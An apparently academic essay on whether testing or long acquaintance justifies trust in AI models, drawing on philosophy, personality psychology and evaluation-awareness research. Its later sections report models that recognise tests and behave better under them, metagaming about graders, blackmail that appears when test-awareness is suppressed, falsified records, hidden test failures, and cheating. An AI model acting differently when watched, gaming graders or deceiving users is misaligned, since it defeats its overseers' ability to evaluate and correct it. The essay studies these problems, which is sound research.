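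A developer has an interest in keeping its customers, so Hardin's account fits companies better than models. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that users place trust in both an assistant and its developer, and that they need to consider how competent each is and whether its interests and incentives are compatible with their own. The employer objection applies to the company too. An assistant that flatters its users may keep them subscribing while it harms them, and the company's interest in keeping them then gives it little reason to stop the flattery.

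### Evidence and monitoring

The main thesis of Simpson's *The Value of Trust* (2023) is that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. He says "normally" because trust also matters to relationships. Suppose a friend says she is innocent of some offence, but the evidence against her is strong. Trusting her would show respect, and refusing might damage the friendship, so you may have some reason to trust her beyond what the evidence supports.

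These reasons are much weaker for an AI model. As far as anyone knows, a developer who withholds trust from a new model doesn't insult it or end a friendship. That might change if it turned out that people owe the model respect, but respect would still be a poor reason to give it access to a hospital's records. Simpson's rule therefore applies more easily to AI than to friendship. But the rule gives no reason to prefer interaction to testing, because either can provide the evidence.

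Trust can also stop people from gathering evidence. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that we can trust objects in the sense that we stop asking whether they will do their job. A climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar simply goes to the appointments it lists. The climber's trust is reasonable if someone has inspected the rope. But a user who stops questioning an assistant's answers also stops finding out which of them are wrong, so even a year of use may give them very little evidence about its accuracy.

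Checking every answer would provide that evidence, but it would also leave less room for trust. Baier compared trust to a "fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected, even if they were healthy. If you say you trust someone to drive straight home and then secretly follow the car, you don't seem to trust them. But parents can lend a teenager the car, buy extra insurance, and still trust the teenager to drive it. Philosophers who discuss monitoring generally accept that a little is compatible with trust and that past some point it replaces trust, but they find it hard to say where that point is.

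A company that approves each command before its coding agent can run it relies mostly on its own checks, and it may be right to do so. Manzini and colleagues describe philosophers who think that when we can't form beliefs about someone's motives, we should depend on external assurances instead of trust. A patient who has never met a surgeon can still have confidence in the hospital because of professional certificates and laws. For AI assistants, Manzini and colleagues want comparable evidence about the assistant's design, the company's practices and third-party oversight. Such assurance takes work. Simpson uses the term "guard labour" for monitoring people and enforcing their compliance, which produces nothing itself. Engineers who spend their days approving an agent's commands are doing much the same work.

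Monitoring also affects what the company can learn. A filter that blocks harmful commands without recording them masks the agent's disposition to do damage. If it records them, the company learns about the disposition without suffering the harm. But if the agent can tell that its commands are being checked, its good behaviour is mainly evidence of how it behaves under checking. To learn how it behaves unchecked, the company has to take some of the risk that the checks were supposed to remove, if only in a setting where mistakes would do little harm.

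### When trust changes the person trusted

Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car even though they suspect the teenager will misuse it. Victoria McGeer describes them as hoping that their trust will eventually bring about more responsible behaviour. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. McGeer and Philip Pettit suggest that it can work because, if I make it obvious that I am relying on you, you may treat my reliance as a reason to do what I want. Alfano, in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, describes this kind of trust as a self-fulfilling prophecy that can lead people "to become or at least simulate" being trustworthy.

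By trusting their child with the car, parents might make the child responsible. If so, when the car comes back undamaged, they may think they have discovered a disposition that they created, much as the electro-fink made the dead wire live. A cautious parent who first hid the keys and watched would have reached a different conclusion, and both conclusions could be correct. This is a good argument for using interaction to learn about people, because some of what we want to know about them doesn't exist until we trust them.

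The argument is weaker for AI models, because a conversation does not change a model's weights. Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I'm going to follow this advice without checking it," and the assistant becomes more careful. The weights already had the disposition to produce more careful answers after such messages. A tester could discover this before release by giving the model the same questions with and without the message. The test would work even if the tester didn't intend to follow the advice, unless the model could detect this.

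Trust can have more lasting effects through a product's stored memories or through retraining. If a developer trains the next version on users' ratings, the users' trust will help shape that version's dispositions, which tests of the current version cannot reveal. But the effect may be the opposite of what the parents in McGeer's example hope for. Users who trust an assistant too much will give high ratings to convincing answers whether or not they are true, which may train the next version to simulate trustworthiness.

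### Trustworthy AI without motives

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer does not depend on whether it has goodwill or a good character. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI, because an AI system has no motives or commitments. Simion and Kelp think the mistake lies in theories of trust that were designed for human beings. They don't think Hawley's commitment-based theory can easily be extended to AI either. If a system were committed to doing whatever its design specifies, then a cancer-detecting system whose design prevents it from recognising simple tumours would be as trustworthy as one that recognises them, since both would keep their commitments. And a self-driving car that never accepted a destination would break no commitments, but nobody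 would call it trustworthy.

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, which for people include moral and social duties and for an AI system come from its function. A system is maximally trustworthy at a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations in that task. The closer it comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is, but whether it is trustworthy without qualification depends on the context. For example, a cancer patient and a hospital's owners may care about different tasks and require different degrees of reliability.

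A system gets its design function from its designers' intentions. It can also have an etiological function, which comes from the history of its kind. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which benefited the animals that had them and helps explain why there are still hearts. Where the two functions conflict in an artefact, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. The defective cancer detector works as its designers intended, but it fails at what cancer detectors are for, so it is less trustworthy than a normal one.

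In the later paper, Kelp and Simion reply to their critics' three main objections. Fei Song, who defends the goodwill theory, argues that current AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that Kelp and Simion's account has the implausible consequence that a machine can betray us. She thinks we can instead trust the larger networks to which AI systems belong, provided that the people in them have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion are not convinced that betrayal by a machine is absurd. They suggest that when we trust something, we expect it to do what it should, and that a system's function determines what it should do. They also point out that people ordinarily say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's battered one. Against Song's proposal about networks, they object that an institution can be systematically racist or sexist even if each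 person in it has goodwill and every machine works.

Dong-yong Choi doubts that having a function creates any obligation. Kelp and Simion reply that a function creates only a limited requirement: the system should do its job when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. So a car's navigation device that nobody has installed violates no obligation. This reply makes the requirement more modest, but it doesn't fully explain why a function should create one at all.

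Carter and Rune Nyrup use the YouTube recommender as a counterexample. If its function is to keep people watching, it could be perfectly trustworthy on this account while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy, but only for keeping people watching. Their answer is consistent with the three-part form of trust, but it doesn't help viewers much, since they presumably want to trust the recommender to do something else. Chatbots could raise the same problem. If people keep using them partly because they flatter, flattery may become part of what explains their continued existence, and a chatbot that flattered its users would then be fulfilling its function.

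Kelp and Simion's account avoids the need for motives, but it leaves much of the difficulty of knowing whether a system is trustworthy. It treats trustworthiness as a disposition, so we have to know what the system would do in normal conditions, including ones nobody has tried. Those conditions are fairly clear for a cancer detector, but not for a general-purpose assistant, which people use as a tutor, a programmer and a confidant. Use may even help determine what a system ought to do, because the first system of a new kind has only a design function. The kind acquires an etiological function only after people have used such systems and benefited from them.

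### The argument from motive

The argument that tests cannot justify trust can now be stated more exactly:

1. To trust a system to do X, a person has to know why it would do X.
2. Pre-deployment evaluation shows only how the system behaves.
3. The same behaviour can come from different motives.
4. Therefore, pre-deployment evaluation does not show why the system would do X.
5. Therefore, pre-deployment evaluation cannot provide the knowledge that trust requires.

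Premise 1 is true on Baier's theory, and on Hardin's if we count interests as motives. Risk-assessment theorists, Hawley, and Kelp and Simion reject it. Those who accept it face a problem, because a model may have no motives to know about. Jones held that only things with wills can be trusted, though she allowed that these could include artificial agents. If current models have no wills, her view implies that we can rely on them but not trust them, no matter what we learn about them or how we learn it.

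Premise 2 is true by definition if evaluation means testing behaviour. But a developer may also find evidence of a model's motives by looking inside the network, as Lu and colleagues did for its assistant character, and can do this before release.

The weakest part of the argument is the step to 4. Two motives may produce the same behaviour in one situation, but they would usually produce different behaviour in some other situation, and a tester can try to create it. Suppose a coding agent reports a bug that it introduced. It may do so because it is disposed to make the program work, or to get a good rating from a reviewer who would have found the bug anyway. The tester can then set up a task in which the reviewer would never find the bug and admitting mistakes lowers the rating. If the agent still reports the bug, a disposition to get a good rating is a much less plausible explanation. We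 often learn about people's motives in the same way, by seeing what they do when honesty would put them at a disadvantage.

This method is limited because some motives would affect a system's behaviour only in situations that a tester cannot create, such as one in which the system has good reason to be certain that nobody can stop it. The available evidence then fits both a good motive and a bad one, a problem known as underdetermination. Statistics can help determine how far a long record of good behaviour reduces this problem.

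The same argument applies just as strongly to ongoing interaction, because users also see only how the system behaves. The women in the example had dealt with their employer for years without discovering his motive. Long interaction does produce real conflicts of interest that no tester thought of, and some of them may help distinguish one motive from another. But a user who notices such a conflict has learned from a new situation, which a tester can reproduce for the next model.

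Users can also ask a model why it did something, but its answer is just another piece of behaviour, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves are poor guides to the advice they give. We can compare a friend's explanation of herself with a lifetime's knowledge of what motivates people. But a model learned to write from people's explanations of themselves, so it can produce a convincing one whether or not anything similar caused its behaviour. Manzini and colleagues cite research finding that people placed more trust in machines that seemed more human, and that human-like behaviour could even compensate for low reliability. A user who comes to trust an assistant after months of friendly conversation may therefore be responding to its manner, and know no more about why it behaves well than they did at the start.

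## Whether knowledge of an agent grows with acquaintance

A translator who has used the same AI assistant for a year may say that she knows it far better than she did at first. She may have learned more facts about it, such as its tendency to mishandle old legal terms. Her predictions of its behaviour may have become more accurate, or she may only have become more confident in them. Her judgements may also have become more resilient, meaning that new evidence is less likely to overturn them. These changes can occur separately. If she learns the assistant's release date, for example, she knows one more fact about it but doesn't predict its behaviour any better.

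An estimate based on more observations is more resilient to new evidence. Suppose one user has checked 10 of an assistant's citations and found 9 correct, while another has checked 1,000 and found 900 correct, so both estimate that it gets 90% right. If each then finds five false citations in a row, the first user's estimate falls to 9 out of 15, or 60%, while the second's falls only to 900 out of 1,005, still almost 90%. The second user is right to change their estimate less, provided that all the citations came from the same system doing the same kind of work. But if the company replaced the model just before the five failures, those failures may be the only relevant evidence, and the long record will make the second user slower to notice the change.

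### Degrees of knowing

Benton holds that knowing a person comes in degrees. We say that John knows Sue better than Rachel does, and people come to know each other better by sharing experiences as well as by learning facts. The amount of contact needed to count as knowing someone depends on the context. If a neighbour asks whether you know the new dentist, you can say yes after one meeting, but someone who has met Barack Obama several times may still not count as knowing him personally. Knowledge of a person can also lapse after many years without contact.

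Philosophers usually treat knowledge of a fact as all or nothing. You either know that the train leaves at nine or you don't, and better evidence doesn't make you know it more. Knowledge of a system's dispositions can still grow, because a disposition, understood as a function from situations to probabilities, involves many facts. A developer can learn how a model behaves in ten kinds of situation and later in fifty, or narrow an estimated error rate from 1–9% to 4–5%. This knowledge can grow through testing as well as through use, so the all-or-nothing view does not by itself favour ongoing interaction. Whether acquaintance makes it grow is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied in people for decades.

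### What acquaintance does for accuracy

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) sets out the psychologist David Funder's four steps from a trait to an accurate judgement of it. The person has to do something relevant to the trait (relevance), and the observer has to be in a position to perceive it (availability), notice it (detection) and interpret it correctly (utilisation). For example, you won't find out that a colleague is anxious if nothing at work worries him, if he shows his worry only at home, if you are looking at your phone when his hands shake, or if you blame the shaking on coffee. One failed step is enough to prevent an accurate judgement, so more time together helps only if it fixes the step that is failing.

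Connelly and Ones combined 263 samples in which observers rated the personalities of more than 44,000 people. The table shows the average correlation between one observer's ratings and the person's self-ratings.

| Observer | Extraversion | Emotional stability | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Friends | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Housemates | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Work colleagues | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
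| Incidental acquaintances | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Strangers | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Work colleagues rated people poorly considering how often they saw them. They had typically known the person for about 30 months, compared with 7 for housemates, yet the housemates' ratings of emotional stability agreed more than twice as closely with the person's own. Connelly and Ones conclude that frequent contact helps a little but that a substantial gain requires intimacy. Intimacy mattered most for traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability, and added little for agreeableness, where people want to look good.

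Letzring, Wells and Funder (2006) drew a related distinction between the quantity of information an observer has and its quality, meaning how much of it bears on personality. Cochran (2017) explains in *Personality Judgment Accuracy* that an hour at a funeral reveals less about a person than an hour at a party, because everyone at a funeral behaves in much the same way. Cochran paired students who had never met and gave them tasks designed to make them closer, have them cooperate or have them compete. The students rated each other after 3 minutes and again after 45. Their ratings agreed better with their partners' self-ratings after the longer time, and when the task left more room for personality to show.

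Forty-five minutes is very early in an acquaintance, and studies that follow people for months find that the improvement soon levels off. In *Agreement in personality trait ratings*, 131 people in 29 small groups rated one another on seven traits three times over six months. Agreement about emotional stability and conscientiousness rose during the first eight weeks, but agreement did not rise for any trait after that. *Longitudinal Changes in Consensus as a Function of Acquaintance* (Park, Kraus and Ryan, 1997) reports that first-year students agreed no better about their dormmates' personalities as the year went on, although they said they had become better acquainted. Agreement between observers is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since they may share a mistake. *Exploring the acquaintanceship effect for the accuracy of judgments of traits* (Brauer, Sendatzki and Proyer, 2024) instead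 compared observers' ratings with people's own. Among 658 pairs who had known each other for between one month and 62 years, the length of the acquaintance made only a minor difference to how well they judged each other's playfulness. Playfulness may be unusually easy to judge, though, because even strangers can do it fairly well.

These results are compatible with the advantage of family and friends if most of the learning happens early. Alternatively, people may stay close to those they already understand and drift away from the rest, in which case accuracy is partly a cause of the relationship rather than a result of it.

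Acquaintance may also change what people get right about someone without changing their overall accuracy. Anyone who predicts that a stranger loves his children and dislikes the dentist's drill will probably be correct, even knowing nothing about him. Psychologists call this stereotype accuracy, and contrast it with accuracy about what sets a person apart. Biesanz, West and Millevoi (2007), in *What do you learn about someone over time?*, found that as acquaintance lengthened, accuracy about people's distinctive features rose and stereotype accuracy fell. The overall match between judgements and self-ratings generally stayed the same. An old friend and a sensible stranger could therefore have similar overall scores, although only the friend knows how the man differs from other people.

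### Confidence that outruns accuracy

People in long or close relationships tend to be sure that they know each other. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, tested whether this confidence is justified. In 57 dating couples, one partner answered questionnaires about sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favourite activities, while the other predicted the answers and rated their own confidence. The predictors were about 80% confident on average. They believed they had exactly predicted about 22 of the 37 answers about activities but had predicted about 11, roughly twice what guessing would have achieved. More confident predictors were more accurate about self-esteem, but on the other three questionnaires the correlation between confidence and accuracy was between −0.09 and 0.17. Partners who were more involved in the relationship were more confident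 on all four questionnaires but, on most measures, no more accurate.

Swann and Gill then followed 40 college roommates from the start of a semester. Over six weeks, their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. The average correlation between their predictions and the roommate's answers rose from about 0.42 to 0.47, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though a study this small could also have missed a modest real improvement. The study gives stronger evidence that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since the two were almost unrelated on three of the four questionnaires at the end of the six weeks.

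A third study, of 55 people in relationships, suggested an explanation. Those who could describe their partner in more detail, and who answered questions about the partner more quickly, were more confident. But people pick up details whether or not they are relevant. Someone who learns that a new boyfriend goes to church and gives to charity may become surer that he has had few sexual partners, because all three seem to fit a moral character, though the first two may be unrelated to the third. Swann and Gill also cite studies in which clinicians became steadily more confident about their clients while their accuracy stayed low.

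After a first conversation, people's sense of how well they know someone is a poor guide to how accurately they can predict that person's answers. Brockbank, Dee and colleagues, in *Asking the right questions?*, had 279 pairs of strangers chat by text for ten minutes and then predict each other's answers to a personality questionnaire. People who could talk about anything predicted their partner better than they would have by guessing a typical person's answers. The improvement was much less clear for those who had to discuss set questions, and questions chosen to be revealing worked no better than small talk. Participants predicted talkative partners more accurately, but their accuracy was not reliably related to how well they felt they had got to know a partner. *Meta-accuracy of personality impressions* describes similar work by Ames and colleagues in 2010, who found no significant evidence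 that people were more confident when they were right, or that more confident people were right more often.

All this concerns predictions about a person's life in general. Swann and Gill point out that people often need to predict only how someone will behave in their own presence. They did not measure such predictions, which may be much easier. In a later paper, *On What It Means to Know Someone*, Gill and Swann (2004) found that members of a group agreed more about how one of them behaved in familiar contexts than in unfamiliar ones. They call such knowledge pragmatic accuracy. It may be all the translator needs, because she wants to know how the assistant will handle her contracts, not how it treats a lonely teenager. But if she recommends it to the teenager's parents, she is making a different kind of prediction, and her experience won't show her that it is less reliable.

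### Whether experienced users predict models better

Direct evidence on whether long-term users predict a model's behaviour better than newcomers is hard to find. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) suggests asking users how often a coding model will produce an acceptable result on tasks from an existing benchmark, then comparing their estimates with the model's actual record. The paper predicts that experienced users will see more unevenness across tasks, but doesn't test this. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), people who often used language models rated a model's performance on a guided search task lower than less experienced people did, but rated the experience of using it higher. They may have learned to be realistic about what models can do, or just expected more.

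The evidence about short acquaintance is better, but discouraging. In an experiment described in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants read a chatbot's system prompt and predicted how it would score on several behaviours. Their errors were large, and talking with the chatbot for ten minutes did not give them an accurate picture of it. They did worst with a chatbot playing a role, whose behaviour also shifted more from one turn to the next. A display of the model's internal activity improved their judgements, especially if it covered the whole conversation. Part of the problem was therefore availability, in Funder's sense, because the conversation alone did not give participants the information they needed. A developer could supply some of that information before release.

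A model's explanations of itself, like detail about a boyfriend, seem to raise people's confidence in their predictions more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample was small and GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

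The difference between stereotype accuracy and accuracy about an individual also applies to models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured how much of the variation in models' behaviour was specific to each model and how much was shared. For capability, the specific share was only about 4%, because models largely found the same subjects hard. For behaviour in agentic tasks, where a model has tools and choices, it was about 97%. Someone who has used several assistants will therefore know much about which subjects a new one finds hard, and long acquaintance with it can add little to that knowledge. Acquaintance can add most about how a model behaves in agentic tasks, but someone who only chats with the model never sees that behaviour.

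Research on acquaintance with models also needs a different standard of accuracy from research on people. Most studies of people compare an observer's judgement with the person's own, but models' self-descriptions are too unreliable for this. In *Strangers to Themselves*, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24 on the paper's measure). Researchers can instead put a model in the exact situation a user made a prediction about and run it a thousand times. They can't do this with people, so it should be easier to find out whether acquaintance improves prediction for AI systems than it has been for people.

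### Depth and breadth

A single user may spend hundreds of hours with one assistant, while its developer may have records of millions of short exchanges without having taken part in any of them. The user's long experience and the developer's many records help with different steps in Funder's scheme.

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes hides the fact that a program has failed its tests. A long-term user will discover this only if a test fails while they are working, they can see the results and do look at them, and they recognise a tendency rather than a one-off lapse. But a user can also see consequences that appear later. An accountant may find in April that an AI assistant misclassified an expense in October, while the developer's log of the October conversation may show only a satisfied user. Over a long project, the user can also notice changes that no single exchange would show.

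Breadth is much better for behaviour that is rare or that depends on who is asking. If the assistant hides a failure in one conversation in 10,000, someone who has 2,000 conversations with it has about an 18% chance of being exposed to one. A developer who samples a million conversations will have about a hundred cases. The developer will have trouble finding them, because nobody can read a million conversations and an automated filter finds mainly what it was designed to find.

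A long-term user also has only one point of view. Connelly and Ones found that two observers' ratings of the same person usually correlated at only about 0.30 to 0.45. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 requires averaging the ratings of five observers if the correlation is 0.45, or ten if it is 0.30. *The more the better but more of which* (2020) reports that judgements of people became more accurate as researchers added situations rated by different observers, though each addition helped less than the one before. Much of the gain came from averaging out differences between the observers. Judgements were also much more consistent across situations when the same observer made them all. An assistant may therefore seem steady in character to its daily user partly because the same person always judges it.

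Developers could combine long and varied experience of a model by collecting reports from a dozen long-term users in unrelated kinds of work. But these users would see only what their own tasks bring out, so it would be a matter of chance whether they saw the relevant behavior. A tester can deliberately set up a situation in which the model has an incentive to hide a failure. However, a test prompt that spells out exactly what the model should do leaves little room for its dispositions to affect its response, so a thousand such prompts may reveal less about them than ten open-ended ones.

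### False familiarity

Acquaintance may mislead people more about AI systems than about other people, because models adapt to their users, often agree with them too readily, and are easy to mistake for human characters.

People adapt to their friends too, but models seem to adapt to users unusually strongly. Lu and colleagues found that how far a model strays from its usual character depends largely on the user's latest message. A user who writes in a dry, careful style may get dry, careful answers and conclude that the model is careful. We can correct such an error about a friend by seeing them with their parents and colleagues, and psychologists count familiarity with someone's social circle as one dimension of knowing them. Most users have never seen their assistant deal with anybody else, so they may predict very well how it behaves with them (pragmatic accuracy) and mistake this for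 knowledge of its general character.

Excessive agreement can make it harder for people to check their beliefs about a model. A user who suspects that an assistant is cautious about medical questions may ask, "You'd always tell me to see a doctor, wouldn't you?" A model that tends to agree will say yes, whether or not it recommends a doctor when someone describes chest pain. The user becomes more confident, but the answer is evidence only of agreeableness. This tendency can become extreme, as it did in 2025 when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Many users would find it hard to detect in their own conversations, since being told they are right seldom seems like a malfunction. A better check is to describe the chest pain in a new conversation, with stored memories turned off and no hint of the expected answer.

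Human-like manners add to the problem because they lead users to expect the character that goes with such manners in people. In people, an apology often goes with regret and an effort to do better. A user who has received several graceful apologies from an assistant may expect it to be more careful next time, although its weights have not changed and the apologies may not even be in its memory. This inference is less justified for a model than for a person, because training may have separately produced traits that tend to go together in people. Manzini and colleagues' evidence that people place more trust in human-like machines suggests that users often make this inference.

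Familiarity with other models gives a better starting point than familiarity with people. In *Strangers to Themselves*, answers to questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour about as well as answers to questions about the model itself. For some purposes, someone new to an assistant who has used five others may predict its behaviour better than a daily user who has used no other. Models differ most in their agentic behaviour, and neither kind of experience replaces watching the particular model do agentic work.

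## Systems that recognise they are being tested

Suppose a coding agent has to free up space on a company's server and finds a note in one folder warning it not to delete the files there. The agent may recognise the job as a test because the folder looks artificial, and it may say so in its reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer or act. It may also guess what the test measures and act on that guess. It will probably leave the files alone if it thinks the test is about respecting warnings, but it may delete them if it thinks somebody planted the note to distract it from the user's instructions.

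A model can recognise a test without saying so, guess wrongly what the test measures, or guess correctly and behave no differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that three things vary partly independently: whether a model detects a test, whether it changes its behaviour as a result, and whether it has an internal signal for the test that researchers can manipulate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from eight experiments on 37 models with publicly downloadable weights. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

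A test can still give valid results when the model recognises it, as long as the model behaves as it would in deployment. *A framework for eval awareness* therefore treats awareness and change in behaviour as separate dimensions. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls behaving the same way in tests and deployment "evaluation invariance", and Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages it. Whether models are invariant matters more than how often they recognise tests, but researchers have measured recognition much more thoroughly.

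### Asking the model

The most direct way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided evenly between tests and real use in both chat and agent work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

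Recognition is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In Needham and colleagues' experiment, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent work, but even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

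*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the experiment with 413 transcripts from tests, including tests that developers now use before release, and 333 from real use. It drew on 20 questions about where a transcript came from, four of them taken from Needham and colleagues, and used for each model the combination of up to five that best distinguished tests from real use. A transcript's score was the share of questions to which the model answered "test". Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than its predecessors, and four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

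Whether a model classifies a transcript as a test can depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks, it classified at most 5% of them as tests, but when they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it classified more than 89% as tests. Both answers may be reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks that somebody once needed done. The question of whether a model recognises a given transcript as a test may therefore not have a single answer.

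The transcripts can also introduce bias. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every model rated real conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with other models. Which model produced a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none. If a researcher takes the real conversations from one company's models and the tests from another's, a model may appear to recognise tests when it is partly responding to writing style.

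Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would recognise without being asked, because a question about testing can itself introduce the idea. The AUROC partly corrects for this, because a question that raises suspicion equally for tests and real conversations doesn't change their ranking. But the results are an upper limit only if the models answer honestly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for dishonest answers.

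Telling a model that it is in real use does not necessarily convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told in the system prompt that they were deployed still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in an evaluation, and similar or higher probabilities when the system prompt was empty. Text written in the style of AI researchers raised the probability by 13% to 27% regardless of the system prompt, so testers can reveal a test through their ordinary way of writing.

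### Reading what the model writes

Developers can also search a model's responses and reasoning for remarks about being tested, which avoids introducing the idea in the model's input. According to Li and colleagues, the first anecdotal sign of evaluation awareness came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus speculated during a task that someone might have inserted a sentence to check whether it was paying attention. In 2025, Apollo Research tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) and found that it reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

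Some of this reasoning seems to come from training that has nothing to do with safety. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined copies of the model o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. OpenAI was training the model only to be more capable at this stage, yet the share of alignment test runs in which it said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In some scenarios, the model wrote at length about hidden graders and how they might calculate its score.

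Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond what the scenario contains, whether the model is in training, in a test or in use. A model can metagame without deciding which of these situations it is in, and o3 sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. A model could also be wrong about how it is graded. For example, it might correctly identify an alignment test but conclude that always following instructions would earn the reward, when the testers wanted it to refuse a dangerous instruction.

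The main weakness of reading a model's reasoning is that the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats remarks about being tested as a warning sign that tests are unrealistic, but states that their absence is not evidence that a model is unaware. Beam's developers compare the rate of these remarks in their safety tests with the rate in deployment. The two rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to get round the model's safeguards. This is mildly reassuring, but Beam might have recognised some tests without saying so.

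One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's scenarios shows why a falling rate of metagaming is hard to interpret. The model had to record values that exceeded a limit and was under pressure to falsify the records. Between late reinforcement learning and the released version of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its reasoning about the grader.

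The prompt also affects how much a model says about testing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and most of the models rarely mentioned a test. Those that did were responding more to how plausible the task was than to how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking stopped even capable models from mentioning a test.

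### Looking inside the network

A researcher with access to a model's weights can look for recognition that the model doesn't express. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that classifies text from the model's activations while it reads. If h is the list of activations and w is a list of numbers that the researcher fits to examples, the probe's score is

w · h + b

The dot means multiplying each activation by the matching number in w and adding the results, and b is a constant. The researcher chooses w and b so that tests score high and real prompts score low, then tries the probe on new examples.

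*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six open models from four families. In every model, a probe on the best layer separated tests from real prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The models' activations therefore carry information about the difference, but this doesn't show that the models use it. The probe may also partly be picking up something that tends to accompany tests, such as tidy wording. To find out whether the information affects behaviour, researchers have to change it in the activations and check whether the model behaves differently.

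Anthropic uses a more elaborate method on its own models. An investigator with tools for examining the network's activity reviews each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. According to cheema, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. OpenAI reports a similar trend in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, with GPT-6.2 Astra showing more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

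But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This gap is serious because a model that refused to steal a password because it suspected a test might score 6 or more, and so might one that took a careless shortcut because it thought nothing was at stake. The first model would look safer than it is, and the second less safe.

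### Changing recognition to see what happens

Anthropic examined whether recognising tests was masking a bad disposition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in ordinary tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of having recognised a test, it sometimes threatened blackmail. This strongly suggests that recognising the tests accounted for some of the good behaviour, although suppressing these signs may also have disturbed something else that restrained the model.

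Other interventions have produced similar results. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reported that steering the activations of several open models towards or away from test awareness significantly changed how readily they complied with harmful requests and conformed to stereotypes. It also considers the opposite danger, that a model will comply more readily in a test because no real person could get hurt.

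One added sentence telling a model that it is being tested can change how it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

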